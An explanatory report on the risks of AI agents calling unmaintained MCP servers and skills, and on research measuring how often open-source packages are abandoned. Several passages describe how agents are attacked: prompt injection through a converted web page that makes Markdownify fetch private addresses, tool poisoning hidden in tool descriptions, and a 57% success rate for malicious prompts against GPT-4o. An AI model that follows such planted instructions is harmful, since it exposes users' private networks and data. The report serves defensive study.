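# Safety risks from unmaintained tools that AI agents can call

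## How agents come to run other people's software

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks. The functions and services the model can call, such as one that reads a file or one that sends an email, are its tools. Many tools are written by people who work for neither the company that trained the model nor the person using it. Some of these people stop maintaining their tools, but anyone can still install them.

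A model without tools can only advise. It usually suggests a list of steps, the user performs them one by one, and the model guesses at whatever it cannot see, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. In 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, a structured way for a model to request an operation in outside software. Developers still had to connect each service by hand, with its own sign-in and error handling, and *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the method differed between platforms. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common standard. A program that offers tools through this standard is called an MCP server, and any application that supports MCP can use it. By the spring of 2025, volunteers and companies had written thousands of MCP servers.

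Between the model and the servers sits the harness, which is the software that runs the model's tool calls, asks the user for permission and installs tools. A coding assistant is one example and a desktop chat program is another. (Hou and colleagues call it the host.)

### One request, step by step

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace what happens when a user asks an agent to turn a web page into a document. Their example uses Markdownify, a real MCP server that converts web pages, PDFs, audio recordings and other material into Markdown, a plain text format for documents.

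1. The harness asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns an entry for each, with a name, a description and an input format. Here the name is "webpage-to-markdown", the description is "Convert a webpage to markdown", and the input format requires one piece of text, the address of the page.
2. The harness puts these entries into the model's context, meaning the text that the model can read at that moment, together with the user's request.
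3. The model works out whether it needs a tool, chooses one and fills in the arguments, which are the values the tool needs. In this case the only argument is the address. The model's output is still just text: the name of a tool and a value to go with it.
4. The harness sends the call to the server, in many cases after asking the user to approve it. Under the version of the protocol that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July 2026, each call travels on its own and carries the tool's name, the arguments and the identity of the calling application. The server's code then runs, fetches the page and converts it.
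5. The harness adds the result to the model's context. The model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool.

In this sequence, the model receives a short description of the tool but never its code. Shi and colleagues collected the entries for 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers on the code-hosting site GitHub, starting with the servers that the most users had starred. About 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, in some 15 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. Only 7% contained any security guidance. The Model Context Protocol specification also gives tool definitions no field for the date of the last update or for whether anyone still maintains the code. Markdownify's web page tool once checked only that an address was not empty. A version that checked addresses carefully could have the same five-word description, so the model would have no basis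 for choosing it over the other.

When a collection of tools is large, the model does not see all the descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the definitions from a typical set of five servers can take up about 55,000 tokens before the model has done any work. Anthropic also reports that models choose less accurately with more than 30 to 50 tools loaded. It therefore lets the model search a catalogue of hundreds or thousands of tools and load only the few it needs, and Microsoft has built a similar search for its own agent platform. Anthropic's search runs over the names and descriptions of tools and of their arguments, so how well a tool is maintained does not affect whether it appears in the results.

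### Three ways a tool arrives

A package is a bundle of code that its author publishes under a name and version number so that other people can install it. A registry is a public catalogue from which people install packages. npm, the registry for JavaScript software, holds many MCP servers. A maintainer looks after a package by reading bug reports, accepting or refusing changes, and publishing new versions.

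Agents get tools as packages that run on the user's own machine, as remote services, or as written skills. These forms differ in who can repair the tool and whether the user would notice a change.

**Local packages.** The Model Context Protocol project's beginner's guide uses a server that reads and moves files. The user adds a few lines to a settings file, and from then on the harness starts the server with npx, which fetches a package from npm and runs it. The command includes the option "-y", which confirms the installation in advance, and doesn't specify a version. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code, a coding harness, include a similar command for installing a server that operates a web browser, but it ends in "@latest", which requests the newest version. A coding agent with command-line access can run such a command itself, even for a server that its publisher has marked as obsolete.

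Repairs to a local package normally come from its maintainer, who publishes a new version. Skilled users can also alter the copy on their own machine if the licence allows it. If the command specifies the latest version, new code can arrive between sessions without the user being asked, so changes are easy to miss. Specifying an exact version, a practice called pinning, keeps the code the same, including its flaws.

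**Remote services.** The user gives the harness a web address and, for many services, signs in through a browser. The code runs on the operator's computers, so only the operator can repair it. A repair reaches every user at once, which is an advantage over packages. But the operator can also replace the code at any time, and the user has no copy to compare it with. MCP lets a server notify the harness when its list of tools changes, though servers don't have to support this and the harness has to subscribe. The notice doesn't cover changes to the code that leave the list the same.

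**Skills.** A skill is a folder of written instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts (small programs) for it to run. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December (*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). The model first sees only the skill's name and description. If a request matches, it reads the instructions and runs any script they call for. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, only the script's output enters the model's context, not its code, so the model doesn't see how the script works, much as it doesn't see how an MCP server works.

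Anyone who can edit a text file, including the user, can repair a skill's instructions, but it is hard to know when they need repair. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a name and a description, but the version number is optional metadata. If the original author corrects a skill, a user's copy of the folder stays the same until somebody fetches the new one. Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if the outside sources it relies on change, and advises users to treat a skill "like installing software".

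### Flaws and repairs

Most packages use other packages. If package A uses package B, B is a dependency of A, and A is a dependent of B. B usually has dependencies of its own, so one installation can bring in code from many strangers. According to the instructions for Markdownify, which Pkg Stats' *mcp-markdownify-server* reproduces, installing the server also installs a separate program called uv and a set of packages in a second programming language, Python.

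A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody can exploit to make software do harm. When a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same label. A patch is a code change meant to remove the flaw.

Markdownify illustrates all of these. Its web page tool would fetch any address it was given, including addresses that only the user's own machine or private network can reach. A researcher at Snyk, a security software company, reported the flaw, which became CVE-2025-5276. NIST's *CVE-2025-5276 Detail* (2025), the entry dated 29 May 2025 in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker could write a prompt that leads the agent to call the tool, request addresses the attacker chose and read the responses. The patch restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses and blocked private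 ones. Shi and colleagues, who call the patch a mitigation rather than a fix, found that it did not fully solve the problem. A user had pointed out that the new check was minimal and open to the same tricks as the outside project it drew on.

Patched code also has to reach the people who run the software. NIST's entry already linked to the code change in May 2025. On 17 May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) still listed every version of the npm package up to 0.0.1 as affected and offered no solution, and Pkg Stats showed 0.0.1 as the package's version. A later form of the record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces as updated on 5 August 2026, lists only versions before 1.0.0 as affected. Advisory pages can be out of date, so the exact date of the repaired release is uncertain. But people who copied the code from its repository, as Markdownify's instructions recommend, could apparently have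 had the patch about a year before people who installed from npm.

Markdownify was still being maintained, as its later release shows. Enterprise DNA, a directory of MCP servers, reported that it had about 3,000 stars on GitHub in November 2026. But its maintainer was short of help. In a notice at the top of the project's page, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, the maintainer asks for help from somebody with a Windows computer, because other people had contributed changes for Windows that the maintainer could not test.

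### Why neglect matters more in an agent's hands

Flaws in a forgotten library do little harm if no program loads it, but an agent can run a forgotten tool on its list as soon as it receives a suitable request.

A tool that runs locally has the permissions of the user's account. The Model Context Protocol guide warns that the file server can do anything with files that the user could do by hand. A local document converter has the same permissions unless someone has restricted it. A remote tool can reach less, but it still has whatever access the user granted at sign-in.

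In an ordinary program, a developer decides in advance which values can reach a library and can block the dangerous ones. An agent's model composes those values while it runs, using whatever it has read. Shi and colleagues gathered 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers and found that 40 of them came into play when the model called a tool. In 43 of the 53, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation, most often a command that the computer then executed. These are published flaws in servers that attracted enough attention for someone to report them, so the proportions may differ among obscure servers.

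Malicious prompts can get models to supply such input. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o 792 prompts targeting these flaws, with no defence in place, 57% of the attempts succeeded. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rate for current agents may differ.

Many tools also bring in text from strangers, such as web pages, emails and bug reports. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same context, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in the material so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. For instance, a page that the agent converts with Markdownify could contain an instruction to convert a second page at a private address, and an unpatched server would fetch that second page.

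The main safeguard in MCP's design is the user. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", but says that a person should always be able to refuse a call and that the harness should show what the model is about to send. This helps users catch a strange address or an unexpected deletion. It helps much less with neglected tools, because an approval prompt with the tool's name and arguments doesn't show whether anyone has maintained its code.

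For years, researchers have measured how often maintainers leave ordinary software packages, how long known flaws go unfixed and how far those flaws spread through dependencies. What do their findings imply for agents that can call thousands of tools?

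## When open-source software counts as abandoned, and how often it happens

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and share. Volunteers maintain much of it and can stop at any time. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. For npm alone, one study estimated that 15% of packages were abandoned, and another estimated 61%. The studies covered different packages and defined abandonment differently.

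### What "abandoned" means

A package is abandoned if somebody once maintained it and nobody does now, whether or not anyone has announced this. Several other conditions resemble abandonment:

- A deprecated package is one that its publisher or registry has marked as something people should no longer use. Its author may still be active, for instance on a successor.
- An archived package has a read-only code repository, which accepts no further changes. GitHub has let owners archive repositories since 2017 and shows a banner on them. The package usually stays in the registry, where people can go on installing it.
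- An outdated copy is older than the newest release. Well-kept packages produce many outdated copies, because their maintainers often release new versions.
- A feature-complete package already does everything its author intended, so it needs few changes or none.

Feature-complete packages are the hardest for researchers to classify, because a finished package and an abandoned one can both go years without a change. It is unclear how many packages are finished. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined the introductory pages of 187 popular projects that had lost their main developers and not found new ones. Only one page described its project as feature-complete, and people were still fixing that project's bugs. But most projects in the dataset were large, and an author who considers a program finished may not say so.

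Some small packages may go unmaintained because they are finished. *Do All Software Projects Die When Not Maintained?* (Nguyen, 2023) compared 13,025 npm packages whose downloads had fallen by at least a fifth from their peak with 13,025 similarly popular packages that had seen no such fall. Packages with archived repositories had a 37% higher risk of a fall, but the effect was weaker for packages of below-median size. This evidence is indirect, since people can keep downloading a package that has serious faults.

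A finished package can also stop working when the software around it changes. For *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023) interviewed 33 developers who had dealt with abandoned dependencies. One was moving a product from Python 2 to Python 3 and had to replace a core library that didn't work with Python 3.

### Counting packages without a recent release

Most large studies infer abandonment from inactivity, because dates are easy to collect for a million packages. In *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems*, Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues (2019) took snapshots of npm and PyPI, the Python registry, between December 2018 and January 2019, and counted a package as abandoned if it had no release in the previous 12 months. About 496,000 of 801,000 npm packages (about 61%) and 74,000 of 130,000 PyPI packages (57%) met this test.

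Vaidya and colleagues warn that this overestimates abandonment. Many npm packages are only a few lines of code, and their developers may consider them finished. The researchers didn't separate finished packages from abandoned ones because they considered the distinction ill-defined. Their count also includes packages that somebody published once, perhaps as an exercise, and never maintained. But obscure packages don't account for the whole figure. The researchers found no sign that heavily downloaded packages were less likely to go a year without a release, and some of the inactive ones had hundreds of thousands of downloads.

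A year of inactivity is a common cut-off, and *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (2020) lists several earlier studies that used it. Avelino and colleagues tested how often such cut-offs misclassify developers by measuring the gaps between commits (recorded code changes) by the main developers of 1,932 popular GitHub projects. A three-month cut-off would at some point have classed 62% of these developers as gone even though they later came back. The error was 18% with a one-year cut-off and 5% with two years.

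*Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) counts a library as abandoned after two years without a release. Maven is the main package system for Java. Of 403,048 Maven libraries first published after September 2014, 206,768 (51%) had no release in the two years before September 2024. The share is this high even though the sample excludes libraries with only one release, which removes the one-off experiments that inflate the npm figure. Of the libraries first published between 2015 and 2021, about one in four had its last release within a year of its first.

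At least one in nine of the libraries that ever stopped releasing for two years later resumed. Hasan and colleagues report that only 6.6% of the libraries ever went more than two years between releases, and they conclude that a return after two years is highly unlikely. But that 6.6% is about 27,000 libraries that came back, compared with 207,000 that had no release in the final two years.

Release dates also don't reflect work that is in the repository but hasn't been released. Hasan and colleagues accept this but argue that releases are what matter to users, who normally get libraries through a package manager. Markdownify's patch supports their argument, since it apparently took about a year to reach npm.

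*An Empirical Study on the Survival Rate of GitHub Projects* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2022) tracked a smaller set of 1,127 repositories from their creation in 2016. They held npm packages, WordPress plugins, and packages for the statistics language R and the web framework Laravel. A typical project had periods of intensive coding followed by long periods of inactivity. Many died in their first year, and the chance of surviving longer than five years was below 50%. Since long pauses are normal, a study with a short cut-off for inactivity will wrongly count some paused projects as abandoned.

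### The 15% figure

In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025) studied how developers react when a package they use is abandoned. They needed cases in which the abandonment was real and had a clear date, so they favored precision (the share of flagged packages that really are abandoned) over recall (the share of abandoned packages that the method flags).

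A package counted as abandoned if it met either of two rules:

1. There was an explicit notice. The owner had archived the GitHub repository, added a "no maintenance intended" badge, or written near the top of the project's introductory page that nobody maintained it any longer. The researchers checked the written notices by hand.
2. At least two years of regular activity gave way to two years of none. Regular activity meant ten or more events a year from contributors, counting commits, comments on reported problems and the closing of such reports. The date of abandonment was the date of the last commit.

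The researchers also tried looser versions of the second rule. Allowing even three commits a year in the inactive period flagged as abandoned too many feature-complete packages that somebody still maintained occasionally. Requiring two years with no activity gave almost perfect precision.

They began with the 1,063,835 packages on npm in 2020 and kept the 36,164 that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between January 2015 and December 2020. They then removed 940 packages that shared a repository with others, because they could not tell which package the activity belonged to, and 7,124 that had never had more than ten recorded activities in any year. Some of these 7,124 might have been abandoned before 2015, and others had so little activity that abandonment would have looked no different from their usual activity.

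Of the remaining 28,100 packages, 4,108 (15%) became abandoned during the six years. Their peak downloads and GitHub stars were similar to those of the other packages, so a user could not have avoided them by choosing popular software.

Miller and colleagues treat their number as a lower bound. Their inactivity rule requires two years of records before and after activity stops, so it could only catch packages that stopped in the middle two of the six years. It also misses packages whose activity declined slowly. The filter for packages with little activity removed a fifth of the popular ones, probably including many that were finished or long abandoned. They add that abandonment may be more common among packages with fewer downloads, which is relevant to agent tools with few users.

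The researchers then estimated how many projects were exposed, meaning they depended directly on one of these packages when it was abandoned. A search of World of Code, an index of nearly all public open-source code, returned about two million candidates. The researchers examined a random sample of 60,000 and found 8,305 exposed projects. From this they estimated that GitHub has about 283,000 exposed projects, an average of 69 per abandoned package. Only about 78,000 of those projects, or 19 per package, had any commits after the package was abandoned. About half of these active projects had no stars, and 8% had at least 100.

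By September 2023, 18% of the active projects in the sample had removed the abandoned package, and projects removed it faster when there was an explicit notice of abandonment.

These counts leave out private code and any project that used an abandoned package only through another package. They would also miss most people who run agent tools, because an index of public code doesn't cover the settings files on users' own machines that list their MCP servers.

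### Technical lag

Technical lag is the gap between the version of a package in use and the newest version available. A user who runs version 2.0 when the newest is 2.3 can close the gap by updating. If the author then stops maintaining the package, a user of version 2.3 has no lag by version number but will never receive another fix from that author. Panter and Eisty (2026), in *MALTA*, call lag resolvable if an update can close it, and terminal if the original project has been abandoned and no update will come.

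MALTA is a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that somebody still maintains a project. It combines three parts, each between 0 and 1:

score = 100 × (0.55 × development + 0.35 × responsiveness + 0.10 × metadata)

The development part is the rate of commits in the latest 18 months divided by the rate in the 24 months before that, capped at 1. This ratio is then multiplied by e^(−t/180), where t is the number of days since the last substantial commit. A project that kept up its earlier rate but had its last substantial commit 180 days ago would get 0.37.

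Responsiveness measures how many pull requests (proposed changes to a project) the maintainers settle, and how quickly. If there have been no pull requests, the formula drops this part and rescales the other two, except for archived projects, which get a zero. The metadata part covers popularity, open problem reports and whether the owner has archived the repository. A score below 40 means high risk, and below 20 means "effective abandonment".

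Version numbers are a poor guide to whether software is maintained. Panter and Eisty gave maintenance scores to 11,047 packages from Debian, a free operating system that distributes other people's software. By version numbers alone, 9,918 of the packages looked low-risk, but 62.2% of these scored below 40. Among the 249 packages with the largest version gaps, two thirds scored 60 or more, because their developers were active and kept releasing new versions.

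The 62% figure probably overestimates abandonment. The researchers assigned a lag of ten years to each of the 3,056 packages that had no commits in the dataset before the evaluation date. The median lag among up-to-date packages in the lowest band is exactly ten years, so at least half of them seem to be in that band because their commit history is missing.

The score also does not distinguish finished packages from abandoned ones, since any package with no commits and no pull requests can score at most 15. When the researchers tested the score without the archive flag, it rated 91% of archived projects as high-risk, but also 55% of unarchived ones. Some of the unarchived projects had surely been abandoned without an announcement, though nobody knows how many.

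### Why maintainers leave and how often someone takes over

Maintainers usually leave because they lose interest, change jobs, start a family or run out of time, according to earlier research that Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu summarise. In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) surveyed the maintainers of 104 popular GitHub projects that had been deprecated, and sorted the causes into nine groups. Some projects end in an orderly way. In a survey that Panter and Eisty cite, the most common reasons for archiving a project were that alternatives had superseded it or that it had evolved into a successor.

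One departure is often enough to leave a project with nobody in charge. Researchers measure this with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. Avelino and colleagues calculated it for 1,932 popular projects by identifying each file's main author. They defined the core developers as the smallest group of main authors who together accounted for at least half of a project's files. In 57% of the projects, this group was a single person. All the core developers left in 315 projects (16%), and new ones took over in 128 of these (41%).

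*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, including much less popular ones, and got far worse results. Almost 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those gained a new one.

Popularity probably explains part of the difference, and the counting rules may explain more. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the latest commit in the repository. Read literally, this rule misses a project in which everybody stops at once, because nobody's last commit is a year older than the repository's latest. Nourry and colleagues checked year by year whether each developer had been inactive for at least a year, so they would catch such a project.

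When a project did recover, one person was usually responsible. Avelino and colleagues received answers from 33 developers who had taken over projects. They most often took over because they used the software themselves. Their most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting access to the main repository, in several cases because the old maintainer was absent or had abandoned the project. Open-source licences let anyone copy the code and maintain the copy instead, but people who installed the original package will not receive the copy's fixes unless they switch to it.

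### Three packages under five definitions

The first of three invented npm packages is a temperature converter with thirty lines of code. Its author published two versions in one week five years ago and has changed nothing since, and nobody has sent a pull request. The second has millions of downloads a month. It had one busy maintainer for years, who published a last version six months ago and archived the repository the same day. The third lost its only maintainer four years ago. Since then, a bot has proposed and accepted a dependency update every week and published a new version every month.

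| Definition of abandonment | Finished converter | Archived package | Only bots commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release for 12 months | Abandoned | Not for another six months | Maintained |
| No release for two years | Abandoned | Not for another 18 months | Maintained |
| All core developers gone for a year | Too small to assess | Not yet | Abandoned |
| Explicit notice, or two active years followed by two inactive ones | Too quiet to assess | Abandoned | Depends on whether a bot is a contributor |
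| Maintenance score (0 to 100) | 15 at most | Between 13 and 52 | About 88, if bot commits count as substantial |

Only the two rows that rely on release dates give the same results for all three packages. They classify the converter as abandoned, although it may be fine, and the package that no person has touched for four years as maintained. They are also late to classify the archived package as abandoned, although its owner has openly closed it.

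The MALTA score for the archived package varies so much because it depends on how promptly the maintainer used to handle pull requests. For a project with pull requests, the archive flag affects only the metadata part of the score, so it can lower the total by at most seven points.

The core-developer test handles bots best. A bot that edits a single dependency list never becomes the main author of half the files, and its later commits show that the human developer last committed long ago.

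### Which definition suits a decision to call a tool

Someone deciding whether an agent should call a tool needs to know whether anyone would fix a serious flaw reported today, and whether the fix would reach the copy the agent runs. The two-part definition that Miller and colleagues use comes closest to answering these questions. Under it, a package counts as abandoned from the day its maintainer posts a notice saying so, and inactivity alone isn't enough to count a package as abandoned.

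The two-year activity rule needs some changes for judging agents' tools, because researchers designed it to study past events. Only actions by people should count, not those by bots. Two years is also a long time to wait before doubting a tool that an agent may call today. A one-year limit would wrongly reject some tools whose maintainers are taking a break, but that does little harm if a maintained alternative exists. For a tool installed from a registry, new releases should count for more than commits. An outsider can't apply the rule to a remote service whose code is private, and has to rely on what the operator announces.

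Packages that never had enough activity to judge whether they are abandoned should get a separate label of "unknown". How to handle an unknown tool depends mostly on what it can access. A converter that only does arithmetic is safe enough to call, but if a tool can run commands or read email, someone should review its code and try to contact its author before an agent calls it.

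## Who builds the tools that agents call, and how well they are kept up

Individuals write most of the tools that agents can call, increasingly with help from AI, but servers published by companies get most of the downloads. Nearly all of these tools are less than two years old. Researchers have counted them repeatedly since 2025 but know much less about how well they are maintained, partly because many surveys exclude neglected projects before measuring anything.

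### Why published counts differ

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, June 2025) was the first large study of MCP servers, covering 1,899 open-source ones. (This is a different team from the Hasan and colleagues who studied Maven.) Later counts are much higher and depend heavily on what the researchers excluded.

Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched GitHub on 14 June 2026 for 24 phrases such as "mcp server". The 325,580 results included only 148,919 distinct repositories, because many matched several phrases. They removed 4,293 empty repositories, 11,541 without a code file and a few others, then kept any repository with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits, which left 33,319. The count is therefore about 149,000 before filtering and 33,000 after it. Both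 counts include applications that use MCP as well as servers.

Duplicates and placeholders also swell the public directories of servers. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected the listings of six directories between late July and mid-September 2025. The listings had 47,426 entries in total, but only 16,950 distinct servers. They discarded 8,890 of the distinct servers (52%) as invalid or of low value. Their rules removed placeholder repositories, unmodified templates, unchanged forks (copies of another repository), and projects whose last commit was over a year old. In a sample of 500 entries they checked by hand, the rules were right 93.5% of the time.

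About 43% of the servers on MCP.so passed the filter, but only 26% of those on MCP Market did. The paper gives both 32% and 42% as the share of projects listed in more than one market. Neither figure fits the totals, so the amount of duplication is uncertain.

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) started with 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub and Smithery, another market. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, removed duplicates and servers with no stars, and used a language model to check that each remaining entry was a real server with clearly described tools. By February 2026, this left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

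### How many servers answer

A remote server can stay in a directory after its operator has switched it off. Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, tested this in July 2026 for *Exposed by Design*. Padilla gathered web addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, markets and internet-wide scans, and sent each one the opening message of an MCP session. An address counted as confirmed if it replied as an MCP server should.

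| Scan | Addresses tried | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

In the three scans with complete records, between 4% and 12% of the addresses answered correctly. Some of the others were ordinary project homepages that never hosted a server, and some may have refused the connection because Padilla had no password, so not every failure was a dead server.

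Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (42%) did not answer as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as previews of unfinished software, test runs and programs on developers' laptops. The scanning method may also explain some of the missing servers. The number of confirmed servers more than tripled between the second and third scans, which is too fast for real growth. Padilla confirmed 640 different servers, and the published totals imply that 151 of them appeared only in the first two scans. Two scans three days apart also can't distinguish a server that closed permanently from one that was restarting or slow to reply.

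While reporting flaws to the people responsible, Padilla found some servers that were still running after their authors had abandoned the code. An author who has lost interest in a server may never decide to switch it off.

The scans covered only servers reachable over the internet. They missed local servers, which run on the user's own machine without a public address and may be the majority.

### What the tools do and who writes them

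Stein sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. About half only read information, for example by searching a database. Another 13% help with analysis or planning, and 36% are "action" tools that change something, such as a file, a website or an account. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because people began installing tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Two thirds of all tools are for software development and other computing work. The number of servers with payment functions rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

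Individuals appear to write most of these tools. Chidambaram and colleagues identified the owners of 28,325 repositories that had enough English documentation to classify, and 21,548 of these repositories (76%) belonged to personal accounts rather than organisations. A personal account can still host a project with many contributors. Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini (2026), in *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub*, found a median of four contributors per repository across 2,297 repositories that they had verified as working MCP software. But these were popular projects, with a median of 156 stars, and less popular ones probably have fewer contributors.

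AI assistants now help write many servers. Stein looked for traces of them in each repository's first 30 days: commits that name an AI as co-author, settings files for a coding assistant, contributions from AI accounts, and mentions of AI tools in commit messages. The share of new servers with at least one of these traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Across the whole dataset the share was 28%, and Claude Code was the most common assistant.

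These figures show that an assistant was involved, but not how much of the code it wrote. They probably miss many cases, since code pasted from a chat window leaves no trace. In a check of 197 repositories, a commercial detector classified the introductory pages of 85 as AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those 85. Part of the rise may also come from the spread of assistants that sign their work.

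### What is known about upkeep

Hasan, Li and colleagues found that MCP servers were healthy by the usual measures. Chidambaram and colleagues report that the servers in that study had more commits per week and gained more stars per year than ordinary open-source projects. This is weak evidence that the maintainers will stay. MCP was less than seven months old at the time, so nearly all the servers were in the busy early period that most software goes through.

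The same study examined the code with a general-purpose analysis program and a scanner made for MCP. It found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and signs of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, in 5.5% (the two groups may overlap). Known bug patterns appeared in 14.4%. Two thirds had code smells, which are patterns such as overlong functions that do no harm by themselves but make the code harder to change safely, including for anyone who takes over from the original author. The researchers found similar maintainability problems in ordinary open-source software.

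Only Guo and colleagues break down servers by the time since their last update. They report that 41% of the 8,060 valid servers had been updated in the previous 90 days, 37% had been updated in the past year but not in the past three months, and 22% had been inactive for more than a year. But MCP was less than ten months old when they collected the data, so hardly any MCP server could have been inactive that long, and their own filter should have removed such projects. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the 22% is not a usable estimate of abandonment, and the other two shares are also doubtful.

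Toeppe and colleagues removed repositories that had gone nine months without a commit, along with unmodified forks and projects containing only documentation. Together, these filters removed 180 of 3,238 candidates. The low number is weak evidence of good upkeep, because their data ended in October 2025, when MCP was eleven months old. Only projects whose commits stopped in the protocol's first two months or so could have failed the nine-month test.

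Other researchers exclude neglected projects because they want to study software that people use. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) started from a market and a popular list of servers. It excluded archived repositories and those with fewer than five contributors, fewer than 100 commits, few stars and forks, or no open problem reports. This removed 1,301 repositories and left 473. These filters suit a study of how servers fail, but the 473 are among the best maintained. Chidambaram and colleagues also left out archived repositories, so their data can't show how many authors have declared their projects closed.

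| Study | Data collected | Candidates | Kept | Main reasons for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | July to September 2025 | 16,950 listed servers | 8,060 | Placeholders, forks, templates, inactivity |
| Toeppe and colleagues | To October 2025 | 3,238 repositories | 2,297 | No working MCP code, inactivity |
| Stein | To February 2026 | 73,338 possible servers | 19,388 | Duplicates, no stars, no described tools |
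| Chidambaram and colleagues | June 2026 | 148,919 repositories | 33,319 | Too few stars, contributors and commits |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Up to 4,110 addresses per scan | 640 over four scans | No valid reply |

### Skills

Counts of skills vary even more than counts of servers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists five directories, ranging from ClawHub, with over 40,000 skills, to SkillsMP, with over 700,000. *SkillsBench* (2026) counts 2,014,000 by adding up several sources, removing duplicates within each source but not between them. Directories also collect skills in different ways. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills.sh lists a skill only if a developer adds it with a particular command, while SkillsMP regularly collects skills from public repositories whether or not their developers meant to publish them.

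Some skills disappear soon after they are published. Gao and colleagues tried to download the 19,830 skills on skills.sh that had at least 20 installations on 4 March 2026, five months after Anthropic introduced the format. They could not retrieve 1,367 of them (7%) because the owners had deleted the repositories or made them private.

People who have a copy of a skill can keep using it, but they rarely update it. The researchers found 3,709 copies of registry skills in other people's GitHub projects. About 70% were almost identical to the original, and 53% of reused skills never changed after being adopted. Users seldom added later changes from the source to their copies, so it makes little difference to them whether the original author is still active.

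The largest study of upkeep, *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), covers skills in GitHub repositories up to April 2026. It draws on 296,051 candidate files from repositories with more than three stars and some recent activity. About 36% had no substantive change after the commit that created them. Even among the 84,200 skills with more than three commits, 58.5% had changed fewer than five times since their creation, and only 4% had changed more than 20 times. Most of the frequently changed skills came with scripts, extra documents or material tied to a particular project.

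Authors usually make their changes to a skill close together. When they changed a skill again, they did so within a week 83% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that authors adjust a skill after first trying it and then leave it once it works. The 83% figure doesn't count the time after a skill's final change, so a skill revised five times in one week and then ignored for six months contributes only short gaps. Some of the skills that stopped changing are surely finished rather than abandoned.

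When authors do try to make a skill safer, the effect is hard to see. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 changes meant to improve security. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15% of the changes, more after 12.5%, and the same number after the rest. Scanners make mistakes, so they may have missed some improvements.

### Do the findings on packages carry over?

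The main obstacle is that MCP only turned two on 25 November 2026, and most of its servers are much younger. Stein counted about 4,900 available tools in January 2025, so about 97% of the tools in the February 2026 dataset were on servers created after that. Half of the repositories that Chidambaram and colleagues kept date from 2026.

MCP servers are still too new for the stricter definitions of abandonment. The inactivity rule that Miller and colleagues used for npm needs four years of records, so no MCP server can meet it before November 2028. The MALTA score from Panter and Eisty needs three and a half years. Even the simple test of two years without a release can apply only to servers whose last release came in the protocol's first weeks.

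An explicit notice, such as an archived repository, is evidence that a server is unmaintained, however new the server is. Researchers could also already take all servers published in, say, March 2025, count how many stopped changing within a year, and compare the result with the one in four found for Maven libraries. None of the studies above does this. The comparison would need care, because the Maven figure leaves out libraries with a single release, while the median repository in the dataset from Toeppe and colleagues had published just one release on GitHub.

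Until someone makes the comparison, the case for expecting more or less abandonment rests on how people produce these tools.

AI assistants have made servers quick to write, which is one reason to expect more of them to go unmaintained. Someone who produced a server in an afternoon has put little work into it and may not understand the code well enough to repair it later. Many servers also have a single author, and can be left with no maintainer if that person loses interest. Many projects never grow beyond a first attempt. Of the 131,727 MCP repositories that contained code and had been active since the start of 2025, 98,408 (75%) had fewer than three stars, fewer than three contributors and fewer than 50 commits.

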